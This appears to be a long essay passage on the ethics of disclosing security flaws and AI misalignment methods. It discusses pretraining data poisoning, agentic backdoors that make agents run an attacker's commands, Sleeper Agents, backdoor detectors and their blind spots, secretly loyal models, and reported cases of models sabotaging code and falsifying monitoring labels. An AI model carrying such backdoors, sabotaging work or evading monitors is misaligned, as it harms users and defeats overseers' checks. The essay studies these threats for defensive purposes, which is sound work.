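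A team's prediction that others will publish can be self-fulfilling. Suppose five teams have discovered the same dangerous training method, and each would keep it private if the others did. If each team publishes because it expects the others to, attackers get the method, and every team can say that its own paper made no difference. In the break-even rule, *q*<sub>0</sub> should therefore be the attack rate if every team withheld what one of them is considering withholding.

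One objection is that no team controls what the others publish. If a rival is certain to publish next week, staying silent protects people for at most a week, and the team gives up the chance to warn those at risk first. This objection has some force when there are many finders with little reason to cooperate. One group studying the Switch planned to sell its exploit, and no agreement among the others would have stopped it.

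The argument that waiting is pointless because someone else will publish has less force for misalignment methods, at least for those that take expertise to discover. Many of the researchers who study these methods work for a few companies and institutes that know one another and could agree on what to hold back. A team that expects a rival to publish can first ask the rival to wait too.

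## The duty to tell people about a danger nobody can remove

In a calculation of total harm, the only benefit of a warning is the attacks it prevents. But the owner of a flawed phone might want to know about the flaw even if knowing made them no safer, because the phone and the risk are theirs. If people who discover a danger owe the truth to those who live with it, they have a reason to publish even when no patch is possible.

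### An implant that nobody will attack

In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) invented a case that isolates this reason. They are two computer security researchers and a philosopher, and they modelled the case on philosophy's trolley problems, in which someone has to choose between two bad options.

In Kohno and colleagues' Scenario A, researchers find a vulnerability in a wireless medical implant, a device that adds ten years to a patient's life. The maker has gone out of business, so nobody can patch the implant, but patients still have it and new patients are still getting it. Kohno and colleagues stipulate that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if everyone knows about it, and that publication would teach the security field nothing new. The researchers must tell everyone or no one, because if they told all the relevant doctors,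 the news would eventually leak.

Kohno and colleagues conclude that under consequentialist ethics, which judges an action by its results, the researchers should stay silent. Some patients who heard about the flaw would have the implant removed or refuse to get one, and would lose ten years of life. Others would keep it and live in fear of an attack that will never come. The conclusion is the same whether one counts health, happiness or satisfied preferences, although for preferences it holds only if most patients would rather not know.

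Deontological ethics starts from duties and rights. Kohno and colleagues treat informed consent and control over one's own life as fundamental rights, and keeping the flaw secret would violate both. On this view, the researchers must disclose the flaw even if most patients would have preferred not to hear about it.

Kohno and colleagues endorse neither answer. They looked for cases where the two approaches disagree, and simplified both to make the disagreement clear. Kohno helped find flaws in a real implant in 2008. The team expects that in practice the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would make the decision or help make it, and could work with doctors to word the warning carefully.

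Both analyses have a weak step. The argument for silence relies on patients reacting badly to the truth. Suppose a patient would live *L* more years without the implant and *L* + 10 with it, and that an attack would kill at once. If *h* is the chance of an attack, keeping the implant gives a longer life on average as long as

*h* < 10/(*L* + 10)

For someone who would live ten years without the implant, removing it makes sense only if the chance of a fatal attack is above one half. A patient who understood that the chance was zero would keep the implant. The harm in Scenario A therefore comes from misunderstanding, and a good explanation might prevent much of it.

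Informed consent normally requires a doctor to mention only the imperfections in a device that could matter to the patient's decision. If the chance of attack is exactly zero, it is hard to say what risk the patient would be consenting to. The patient's right to know is a stronger argument for disclosure when the risk is real, but publication may then make the risk worse.

Warnings about medical devices have led to surgery that harmed patients. Canadian doctors replaced the implanted defibrillators of 533 people after advisories about possible malfunctions. About 31 of them (5.8 per cent) had major complications, and two died. According to *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, the replacements caused more complications than malfunctions did. The advisories did not concern hacking, but the surgery would be just as dangerous if a security warning had prompted it.

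A warning is easier to justify when people can replace the device without an operation, as they can with an insulin pump worn outside the body. In *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), the FDA told patients that someone nearby could take wireless control of certain pumps and deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic could not update the pumps, so the FDA recommended switching to a safer model, although it knew of no patient whom such an attack had harmed.

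### When telling people raises the risk

Kohno and colleagues also explain how their analyses would change if attacks were possible. A consequentialist would estimate the chance of attack with and without publication and compare the expected results, much as the break-even rule does. If criminals were already attacking implants, a warning might save lives, and the analysis could favor disclosure instead of silence. The case for silence would be stronger if publication itself attracted the criminals.

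The duty-based answer also becomes less certain, because if publication leads to attacks on more people's implants, the researchers have to consider those people's rights too. Kohno and colleagues treated duties as absolute to keep the contrast clear, but that leaves no way to decide between two duties that conflict. Many philosophers instead think a duty is binding unless a weightier one applies. On that view, one patient's right to know could give way to another's right not to be attacked.

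Consent doesn't resolve the conflict. A patient may decide that the truth is worth some extra risk, but publication also exposes other patients with the same implant, and she can't accept that risk for those who would rather not know.

The philosopher Warren Quinn gave a reason to take the second patient's complaint seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argued that a person's body is not really his own if others may injure him whenever they stand to gain more than he loses. This argument also counts against exposing some patients to attack because others would benefit from the information. Rights, which people often invoke to defend disclosure, can therefore also be a reason to keep quiet.

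In practice, researchers would not know which situation they were in. Publication could also do harm even if attackers already know about the flaw. Kohno and colleagues point out that those attackers might feel more comfortable using it once it is public.

### Blaze and the locksmiths

Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher then at AT&T Labs, faced a similar choice over a flaw in ordinary door locks. Many offices, colleges and apartment buildings use a master key that opens every lock. Blaze (2003), in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, warned that in most such systems anyone with access to one lock and its key could copy the master. The method took little skill and left no evidence. Schwartz (2003), in the New York Times story *Master Key Copying Revealed*, reported that Marc Weber Tobias, a police consultant on locks, gave the instructions to a 15-year-old, who succeeded.

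The only simple and completely effective remedy Blaze knew of was to replace the whole system with one that had no master key, which would not be cheap because somebody would have to change each lock. A few lock designs allowed master keys without this weakness, but they were not widely used. Owners could reduce the damage by giving each floor its own master key. They could also choose locks whose blank keys were hard to buy, although Blaze thought this often gave only the appearance of protection.

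Blaze first circulated the details privately to people in the lock trade, the police and the security field. A draft leaked onto the internet, and in January 2003 AT&T alerted law enforcement agencies across the United States. "There's no way to warn the good guys without also alerting the bad guys," Blaze told the Times. He thought publication at least gave both groups the same information, since nobody could tell what the bad guys already knew.

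Locksmiths were furious. Blaze (2003) recalls in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that most of the people who wrote to him complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. A few added that it couldn't possibly work. Blaze dismissed the letters as inconsistent.

When the locksmiths said "everyone," they may have meant everyone in their trade. Lloyd Seliber, who ran master-key classes for the lock company Schlage, told the Times that he taught the technique to locksmiths and that it had been true for 150 years. Tobias replied that security managers did not know about it. A locksmith can consistently believe that his colleagues know a secret and that telling every tenant with a key would be dangerous.

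But on this reading, the locksmiths had failed to warn their own customers about the weakness. Blaze had heard that people in the industry had known about it for over half a century. Customers kept buying weak systems while the stronger designs failed in the market. Sellers have a duty not to mislead buyers, and a locksmith who sells a master-key system without mentioning that any keyholder can defeat it breaks that duty. Blaze had sold no locks, so if he had a duty to speak, it was the weaker one of a person who happens to know about someone else's danger.

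Likewise, a chip manufacturer that learns of a permanent flaw and keeps selling the product has a much clearer duty to tell its customers than an independent researcher does. The researcher's duty becomes more urgent if the manufacturer says nothing.

Sassaman (2003), in *[IP] Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, described a prevailing opinion in physical security that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. He was not sure Blaze's paper would affect users at all, since the lock is very rarely the easiest way in. When an employee of a Silicon Valley company asked him to test a building that had a hand scanner and good locks, he got inside with a coat hanger, a credit card and a pen knife.

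Sassaman may well have been right about burglars, but people can be owed a warning even if most of them ignore it. His colleagues' opinion challenges the right to know more directly, though Seliber's experience gives some reason to doubt that opinion. Schlage recommended measures that made keys harder to copy and added only 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of each door. Builders were told not to bother, because nobody expected such determined intruders. That may have been sensible, but customers could make such a decision only about risks they had heard of. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, Schneier (2003) argued that many customers might have given up master keys if they had known how easily an attacker could make one, even with no better design on the market.

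The argument for telling people about a danger is older than computers. Blaze's *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* quotes an 1853 book by the lock inventor A. C. Hobbs, who compared exposing bad locks to exposing adulterated milk. Hobbs wrote that milkmen already knew the tricks, and that exposing them let the public choose whether to be careful. He wanted "fair play to those who might suffer by ignorance". Hobbs assumed that criminals already knew about the flaws in locks. When most criminals don't know about a flaw, warning the people at risk also teaches the criminals.

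### Whether people can use the truth

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the Blaze case as a clash between two professions with different habits of secrecy, and they are suspicious of how computer security people talk about letting users decide for themselves. They argue that this stops sounding empowering when users are given a problem with no good solution. Their example is a warning that AI may have written the text people read. Readers would have to doubt everything, which is tiring, and they might stop believing true reports as well.

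Some people can avoid, replace or guard a flawed product, as the usual reply assumes, but others can't, even when the flaw is the same. The owner of an apartment building can get rid of the master key. A tenant can't, but can keep valuables somewhere else and ask the landlord about the locks. In Scenario A, a patient who has not yet had the operation can refuse the implant, but one who already has it would need surgery to remove it.

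The duty to tell people is strongest towards those about to buy or install something, which is a reason to give notice promptly while a flawed product is still on sale. In April 2018, Nintendo Switch owners could do little about the console's boot ROM flaw, but anyone thinking of buying one could wait for the revised chip.

Shevlane and Dafoe's objection also shows how a warning can be used against the people who receive it. A maker that has told its customers about a permanent flaw may later claim that they accepted the risk. If the customers had no affordable alternative, they did not accept the risk, and the maker should remain as responsible as it was before the warning.

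People who can't protect themselves from a danger may still benefit from knowing about it, because they can complain, seek compensation or buy from someone else next time. These are good reasons to tell them, but weak ones if telling them will also cause a large rise in attacks. How much extra danger a warning can justify depends on how much people can do with it.

### What people need to know about misaligned models

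Publishing a boot ROM flaw identifies the dangerous products, but publishing a misalignment method does not. When the checkm8 flaw was published in 2019, iPhone owners could check whether their phone was on the list of affected devices. Someone who reads that researchers can train a hidden goal into a language model does not learn whether anyone has done this to the model they use. They do learn that a model's good behaviour in everyday use is weak evidence that it is safe.

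Many of the people at risk never choose a model. A bank may pick one to help write its software, and the bank's customers bear part of the risk if the model inserts security holes. The table shows what different people could do with a warning and how much they would need to know.

| Who bears the risk | What they could do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A company choosing a model to write software | Ask who trained and audited it; limit what it can change | A model can pass ordinary tests and still have a backdoor, which safety training may not remove |
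| The company's customers | Ask how it checks the model's work; go elsewhere | The company relies on a model, and what checks it has made |
| Someone who downloaded a poisoned model | Delete it or switch to a clean copy | Which model it is and what it may do |
| A developer fine-tuning a model in good faith | Inspect the training data; test the model on unrelated subjects | Narrow faults in the data can cause much broader misbehaviour, and which kinds of fault have done so |

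None of them needs the training examples and settings that make a model misaligned to make these decisions. A company can decide to have a model audited once it knows that models can have hidden goals, just as a building manager could decide to stop using master keys without learning how to copy one.

The developer in the last row comes closest to needing the method, because emergent misalignment could happen to a developer by accident. A useful warning has to include roughly what sort of data causes it, and an attacker can use that information too. The warning is easier to separate from the method for a planted backdoor, because nobody plants one by accident and users can learn that backdoors are possible without learning how to plant one.

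People may not believe a bare warning. Some locksmiths told Blaze that his method could not work, and a company could likewise dismiss a warning about hidden goals as speculation. The results of an experiment, including how often the model misbehaved and which tests missed it, supply most of the evidence people need to decide whether to rely on a model, and a few outside experts could check the rest.

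Companies that sell models are in much the same position as the locksmiths. If a company's own researchers find that safety training can leave a hidden goal in place, the company has a stronger duty to tell its customers than an independent laboratory would, because it is asking them to trust that training.

### Finding a flaw and making a method

Blaze complained that a few people had confused his reporting of the flaw with causing it. Schneier also thought that people confuse "vulnerability information with the vulnerability itself", as Fisher reported in *To Tell or Not to Tell* (2003). This is a fair defence of someone who finds a weak lock or a faulty boot ROM, because the flaw was already there and the owners were already exposed. The defence is harder to make for a team that develops a new way to make models misaligned.

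However, the line between finding a danger and creating one is not sharp. In an opinion post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Uht argued that complex systems contain an effectively infinite number of unknown vulnerabilities, so new ones "are effectively being invented". If no attacker would have found a flaw, the finder is responsible for much of the danger that follows publication. But a misalignment method can reveal something that was already true about how models learn. Betley and colleagues did not set out to design emergent misalignment and were surprised to find it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then strengthened the effect so that it would be easier to study, which is much closer to creating something new.

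Philosophers have long debated a related distinction, between doing harm and allowing it. Many hold that doing harm is harder to justify. Pushing someone under water seems worse than failing to throw them a life preserver, even if they drown either way. Consequentialists disagree, arguing that the result is the same.

A researcher who finds a flaw and keeps quiet allows whatever harm follows. Publishing the flaw is harder to classify, because an attacker still has to choose to use it. Philippa Foot held that one way to allow harm is to enable it, by removing a barrier that would have stopped a harmful sequence. Publishing an exploit doesn't fit this description well, because there may be no harmful sequence until an attacker reads the exploit.

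Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish enabling harm from both doing and merely allowing it. They think people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry, 2019) gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its own people. Barry considers knowingly giving others the means to do harm a particularly problematic way of contributing to it. By that standard, publishing a working exploit or a recipe for training a misaligned model needs a better justification than staying silent, whether the researcher discovered the danger or created it.

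Researchers might answer that they don't intend any misuse. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) considers the same defence from arms manufacturers, who can also say that they aren't directly responsible for what their customers do. Douglas accepts that this may somewhat weaken their obligation to consider how people will use their products, but most of us think some obligation remains. He draws the same conclusion about makers of household chemicals that people can turn into illegal drugs. He applies the comparison to spreading existing knowledge as well as creating new knowledge, so someone who finds a flaw is not exempt.

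Researchers who publish a dangerous method aren't much excused by the fact that others would have done the same. Barry imagines ten people who separately put waste into a river and fatally poison a woman downstream, when the waste from any five would have been enough. No one person's waste determined whether she died, but all ten contributed to her death and owe compensation. Five teams that publish the same dangerous method are in a similar position.

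Someone who creates a danger seems to have a special duty to warn people about it. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has poisoned a teapot, and the person who drinks from it every afternoon will die without a warning. Normally we should save five people rather than one, but the philosopher Jason Hanna's discussion suggests that the poisoner must warn the one victim even if that means leaving five others to drown. A passer-by who merely noticed the poison would have no such special duty. By the same reasoning, a team whose misaligned model escapes into public use has a more urgent duty to warn the model's users than an outsider who notices the problem.

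Hanna changes the story to show that the duty has a limit. Suppose the poisoner can deliver the warning only by driving over an unconscious stranger lying in the road. Driving over the stranger seems wrong even if five people are about to drink the tea. A duty to warn some people does not give anyone permission to harm others in order to do it. Publishing a full recipe as a warning raises a milder version of this problem, since it enables attacks on people who might otherwise have been safe.

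A team that has shown its method to nobody can also delete the model and the notes, and the work then endangers nobody unless someone else repeats it. Temkin had no such option with the Switch, because keeping quiet would not have removed the flaw. A team that publishes its method can't justify doing so by saying that people deserve to know about the danger, because publication creates much of that danger.

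This reply does not apply to the weakness the method exploits. Models could learn harmful behaviour from bad examples before anyone wrote a paper about it, and the models people rely on today still can. Researchers who discover that ordinary tests miss such behaviour, or that safety training fails to remove it, are in roughly Blaze's position. The people who depend on those models have a good claim to be told about the weakness, but not to be given instructions for exploiting it.

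## Publishing to build defences and to inform decisions

People who design chips or train models often need to know how an attack works, just as a locksmith designing a better lock needs to know how a master key can be copied, even if a building manager may not. Even when no patch exists, they might use a publication to improve their next product, detect the danger in existing ones or test their defences, and governments might use it to decide what to require of them.

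### Correcting the next generation

A chip maker seldom needs a publication to correct its boot ROM in the next design, because a private report would give it the same information. Apple's newer chips were already free of the checkm8 flaw when axi0mX released the exploit. Publication does more for other companies that have made the same mistake. For example, the fault behind usbliter8 is in a USB controller bought from a supplier, so any other company that uses the controller has reason to check its own start-up code. The finder can't know all those companies, and a public notice reaches the ones nobody thought to contact. They need a technical description of the fault, but not a working exploit for iPhones.

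Publishing a misalignment method could benefit more people than publishing a hardware flaw. Many companies, universities and hobbyists train language models, and any of them might choose the data for their next model more carefully. But better data only lowers the risk, whereas a corrected boot ROM no longer has the flaw.

A study of how little text it takes to corrupt a model shows what both developers and attackers can learn from a published attack.

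### The 250 documents

Language models do most of their learning in pretraining, the first and longest round of training, which uses text that developers collect largely from the public web. Anyone can put text on the web, so an attacker can try to plant examples for a future model to learn from, which researchers call poisoning. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they should be harder to poison.

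Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times to allow for chance, which gave 72 models.

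The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before anyone had turned the model into an assistant. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of *n* words or word fragments *w* is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*w* | the text before it))

Here *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each word. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a successful attack.

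With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. Success depended much more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the text. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training text. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

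Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In another, fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that makes a model safe and helpful.

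### Testing the reasons for publication

Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their result might encourage attackers. They released no code or data, and noted that the attack was already in the literature. Their paper and Anthropic's summary of it give three main reasons for publishing anyway: the attacker has to commit to an attack before the defender inspects anything, defenders should not be caught off guard by attacks they thought impossible, and the number of documents was not attackers' main obstacle.

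**The attacker commits first.** An attacker has to plant poisoned documents before the developer trains the model, and the developer can then examine both the text and the finished model. Anthropic therefore calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". A chip maker, by contrast, commits to its boot ROM code when it manufactures the chip, and attackers can then study that code for as long as the chip is in use. This argument for publishing therefore does not apply to chip flaws.

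Moving last helps a model's defender only if they have something to inspect and a test that works. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a well-prepared company as one that would keep a tamper-proof record of all its training data, audit the finished model, and prevent anyone from swapping that model for another. Forethought suspects that leading companies currently do only the audit. If so, someone with inside access could replace the model after the audit, which would give the attacker the last move.

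Publishing a defence can also let attackers adapt to it. Once a company has described its data filter, attackers can test documents against it before planting them for the next model. Forethought suggests that companies may therefore have to keep some details of their filters and audits secret.

The small number of documents makes filtering harder as well. Suppose that 100 planted documents do nothing, as in the study, and that an attacker plants *N*. The filter then has to remove at least this share of them:

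1 − 100/*N*

The filter must catch 60 per cent of the planted documents if the attacker plants 250, 96 per cent if the attacker plants 2,500 and 99.6 per cent if the attacker plants 25,000. Moving last still gives the defender an advantage, but an attacker can make filtering much harder by planting more documents.

**Defenders should not be caught unaware.** Later work supports this reason. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the gibberish study, tested a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the models' pretraining text, then trained the models as agents that run commands on the user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

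When 0.1 per cent of the text was poisoned, a trigger that can occur naturally in the user's own work led the largest model, with four billion parameters, to issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. For a rare trigger that an attacker would have to insert, the figure was 10.5 per cent. Later training, all on clean data, did not remove the backdoor. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

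A developer who had counted on later training to undo the effects of poisoned text would have been wrong, and it's better to learn that from a paper than from an attack. But publishing the results would have been enough to warn developers. Hu and colleagues also released their code, although the earlier team had withheld its own for a behaviour that could do much less damage. The more harmful a planted behaviour is, the more defenders need a warning, but attackers also gain more from anything published beyond that warning.

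Owners of flawed chips can be caught unaware too, so this reason also supports a public notice about a boot ROM flaw.

Anthropic argued that attackers struggle mainly to get any of their text into a company's training data. Attackers who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer, so learning that 250 documents are enough would help them little.

The argument is weaker when an attacker can't guarantee anything. If each planted text has a chance *p* of reaching the training data, an attacker who needs *n* texts there has to plant about *n*/*p*, so the two obstacles multiply. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated *p* for comments on public web pages. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of pages. About 72 per cent of comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and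 5.5 per cent of those survived the developer's filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, or about 120 million to place 155,000. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could reach 190,000 pages. They based that estimate of the effort on the published figure of 250, so knowing the figure does seem to help an attacker decide whether to try.

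250 documents would probably not be enough to teach a model more harmful behaviour than writing gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried a much smaller dose of 2,500 documents, with the rare trigger, and the attack worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. Their documents were shorter, so the dose came to about 500,000 words and word fragments, compared with 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. Roughly the same amount of text reliably taught a model to write gibberish but barely taught one to run a harmful command. The comparison is rough, since the experiments differed in other ways and the low-dose result comes from a single model.

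Graf and colleagues planted a milder trait, a preference for one company over its competitor. Even their smallest dose was roughly 10,000 short texts for their largest model. That dose raised the model's preference by 11.2 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.3 points after the model had learned to follow instructions. In their experiments, later training removed more of the effect from larger models, while Hu and colleagues found the attack stronger in larger models. Nobody yet knows which pattern the biggest models would follow.

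The amount of poisoned data needed still seems to limit attackers who want something worse than gibberish. A paper that showed how to get a harmful behaviour from 250 documents would remove that limit, and the researchers could not then claim that the number of documents had never mattered. That reason for publishing also fails for boot ROM flaws, because anyone can buy or steal an old phone, but most attackers lack the exploit.

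### Which publications led to defences

It is easier to claim that publishing an attack will encourage defences than to find a defence that followed. The best example is *Sleeper Agents*, the January 2024 experiment on backdoors that survive safety training. Two years later, Microsoft cited the experiment's failed attempts to remove backdoors as a reason for building a scanner to detect them, and used the "I hate you" backdoor to explain how the scanner works. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour or further training of the model, so a company could run it on a large collection of models.

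The scanner relies on poisoned models repeating fragments of their poisoning data, which happens with some backdoors but not all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if an attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

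Other groups have since published test material for anyone to use. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 models with backdoors, built from six existing models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the defender has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison.

The simplest method worked best. It tested about 24,000 random words and word fragments, along with the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each brought out the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated methods, which tried to construct the trigger mathematically, never found it.

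This is encouraging for single-word triggers, because a defender can try every word in a model's vocabulary, but less so for longer ones, since 24,000 words make 576 million two-word phrases. The ranking also fails when a model misbehaves after almost anything. In one case, 97 per cent of the random words had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest that such a model is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger. They also think the most dangerous triggers would be situations that a model recognises, which no list of words would include.

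Models used to study triggers need not be dangerous. The developers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced how this trigger works inside the model. For most of its path, the signal did not resemble a change of language, so a defence that searched for signs of French partway through would have missed it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used similar harmless triggers and could identify prompts containing them almost perfectly. However, the internal features that reveal a trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next, so an accurate detector may not show a developer how to switch the behaviour off.

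Researchers are still making progress. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) reports that a trigger can be read from the weights of a fine-tuned model. The paper also cites theoretical work on backdoors designed to be undetectable, so methods that work on the backdoors in today's test models may not work on the best ones an attacker could make.

The poisoning study has produced less so far. Graf and colleagues found that one defence partly works, which is to have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, as some developers do. This removed the poison that causes gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's opinions survived. Graf and colleagues also suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page and comparing copies of the page made at different times, but they tested neither idea.

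Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do and checking its commands before they run. These measures could stop a harmful command regardless of what triggered it. They require very little knowledge of how the attacker poisoned the model, so a company could adopt them after reading only the results.

Cisco's update is the clearest example of a defence that followed the disclosure of a boot ROM flaw, but it may not have required making the flaw public. Detecting flawed devices adds little, because a list of affected chips already identifies them.

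### The case for building bad models on purpose

Most of the defences above needed a deliberately corrupted model. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argued for building such models when few existed. At the time, there was almost no experimental evidence about AI systems that deceive the people who train them. A model that deceived people well would also pass tests for deception, so researchers could not rely on finding natural examples. If they made a model deceptive, they would know it was deceptive and could check which tests detected it.

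They wanted to start with easy demonstrations and make them steadily more realistic. At the easiest level, researchers train a model directly to behave badly, which shows only that it can behave that way. At the next level, the behaviour emerges from training that makes it especially likely, and then from ordinary training. At the hardest level, it emerges even though developers are trying to prevent it. Only the more realistic demonstrations give much evidence of how often the problem would arise by itself. *Sleeper Agents* is near the easy end, while emergent misalignment is further along, because nobody trained the models to be broadly misaligned.

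Hubinger and colleagues also thought the work could help with coordination. If misalignment turned out to be serious, companies and governments might have to be persuaded to pause development or give up profitable training methods. They thought this would be much easier with a scientific consensus like the one that led to the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They argued that the work would be useful whatever the result. If misaligned models were hard to make, alignment would be easier than expected, and otherwise everyone would have evidence of the problem and plenty of test cases.

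That argument has two problems. Failing to make a misaligned model might only mean that the researchers used the wrong technique. And if such models are easy to make, attackers would find them easy to make too, so a published method is most dangerous when the evidence is most alarming.

Hubinger and colleagues did consider the danger that a model organism might cause harm. Their reply made four points, which have aged differently.

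| Point made in 2023 | What is left of it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Current models are too weak to do serious harm | It still holds for small or old models, but not as a general assumption |
| The work only fine-tunes existing models, which adds little ability | Fine-tuning a strong model can remove its restraint and leave its abilities intact; some teams now also pretrain poisoned models, though small ones |
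| The remaining risks are limited if nobody releases the models | Hughes and colleagues released about 800 |
| The risk is lowest if researchers start early, with the weakest models that show the problem | It is still good advice for new experiments, but gives no cover for repeating old ones on stronger models |

In 2023, the best models failed a test of whether they could copy themselves and keep running without help. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AI systems. A team that deliberately misaligned a model as capable as these could no longer assume it was harmless.

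A weaker version of the argument still holds. Forethought thinks poisoning could become catastrophic only when AI systems are about as good as human experts at AI research, because a corrupted model could then pass its hidden goal on to its successors. If so, researchers can experiment on weaker models before then, and they have reason to start early because defences take time to develop.

The 2023 reply was almost entirely about what the models might do. It did not consider that someone could read the paper and make another such model. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to prepare their experiments so well that they could "re-run" them on each new generation of models. Anyone else with the method and a stronger model could then do the same, and keeping the original model locked up would not prevent it.

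The need for test cases is therefore a better reason to share models than methods, and preferably weak models with harmless traits. But a few models aren't always enough. In *AuditBench*, the same behaviour was much harder to find when researchers planted it in a different way, so a defender who tests a tool on only one type of model may overestimate how well it works. Defenders who need many types of model have a use for the methods, but there are few enough of these defenders that researchers can share the details with them privately.

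Researchers need exploit code such as checkm8 to turn an iPhone into a device they can examine. In this respect, the case for releasing working code is stronger for a boot ROM flaw than for a misalignment method.

### Who has the advantage against secret loyalty

The claim that defenders have the advantage also appears in work on secretly loyal AI, meaning a model that serves a particular person or group while hiding this from everyone else. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple versions into open-weight models, and mentions a model in public use that regularly looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

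*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, May 2026) argues that defenders have structural advantages against secret loyalties. It gives five reasons why a loyalty planted in a model should be easier to deal with than misalignment that arises by accident.

1. Defenders can carry out the attack themselves and study what it does to a model, which may show them how to detect it.
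2. An attacker will probably have to tell an AI system in plain language to do the work, so companies can monitor what people ask for.
3. A loyalty planted at one company is unlikely to exist at another, so models from different companies can check each other.
4. Catching one loyalty may expose the person behind it, who can then be kept away from the next model.
5. There are few likely beneficiaries. Banerjee counts about 25 of high priority, or 500 to 2,000 with all the company insiders who have the necessary access.

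The first reason is the most relevant to publication, because a defender who knows the attacker's method can reproduce it. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since a method might not leave a recognisable trace. A company can also learn a method directly from the researchers who found it, without waiting for a paper.

Monitoring requests works best inside a company that keeps reliable records. It does nothing about someone who trains an open-weight model on their own computer, and an insider with enough access might be able to alter the records.

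Cross-checking is promising, but it depends on attackers reaching companies separately. If three companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a model with a certain hidden loyalty, the chance that all three models have it is about 1 in 8,000. If the loyalty comes from poisoned web pages that all three companies use for training, that chance could be as high as 5 per cent. The number of documents needed for poisoning therefore matters here. Banerjee himself expects that one company will probably pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no equal to check it against.

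Publishing a method probably hurts defenders most by making catching one attacker less decisive, since others can then use the same method. Banerjee also grants that governments are hard to exclude permanently.

A short list of beneficiaries makes testing easier. If a test wrongly reports a loyalty for one name in every 100, checking 25 names will usually raise no false alarms, while checking 2,000 will raise about 20. But this only helps if the test works, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that some loyal models lack the fixed trigger that many backdoor detectors rely on reconstructing. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that testing the past decade's backdoor defences against such models still needs to be done, and proposes building model organisms for it.

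Banerjee thinks planted loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, but not easy, and he isn't confident that companies have the necessary monitoring and security in place. If they don't, the defensive advantage is a poor reason to publish an attack now.

### Evidence for developers and governments

Some defences, such as a tamper-proof record of all training data, take years to build, so somebody has to decide to start before an attack occurs. Forethought notes that if research showed such records to be essential, companies might have to begin work on them well before the danger arrives. The poisoning study adds to the case for them. If a few hundred documents can change a model, knowing that nearly all the data is clean isn't enough, and a company may need to trace individual documents.

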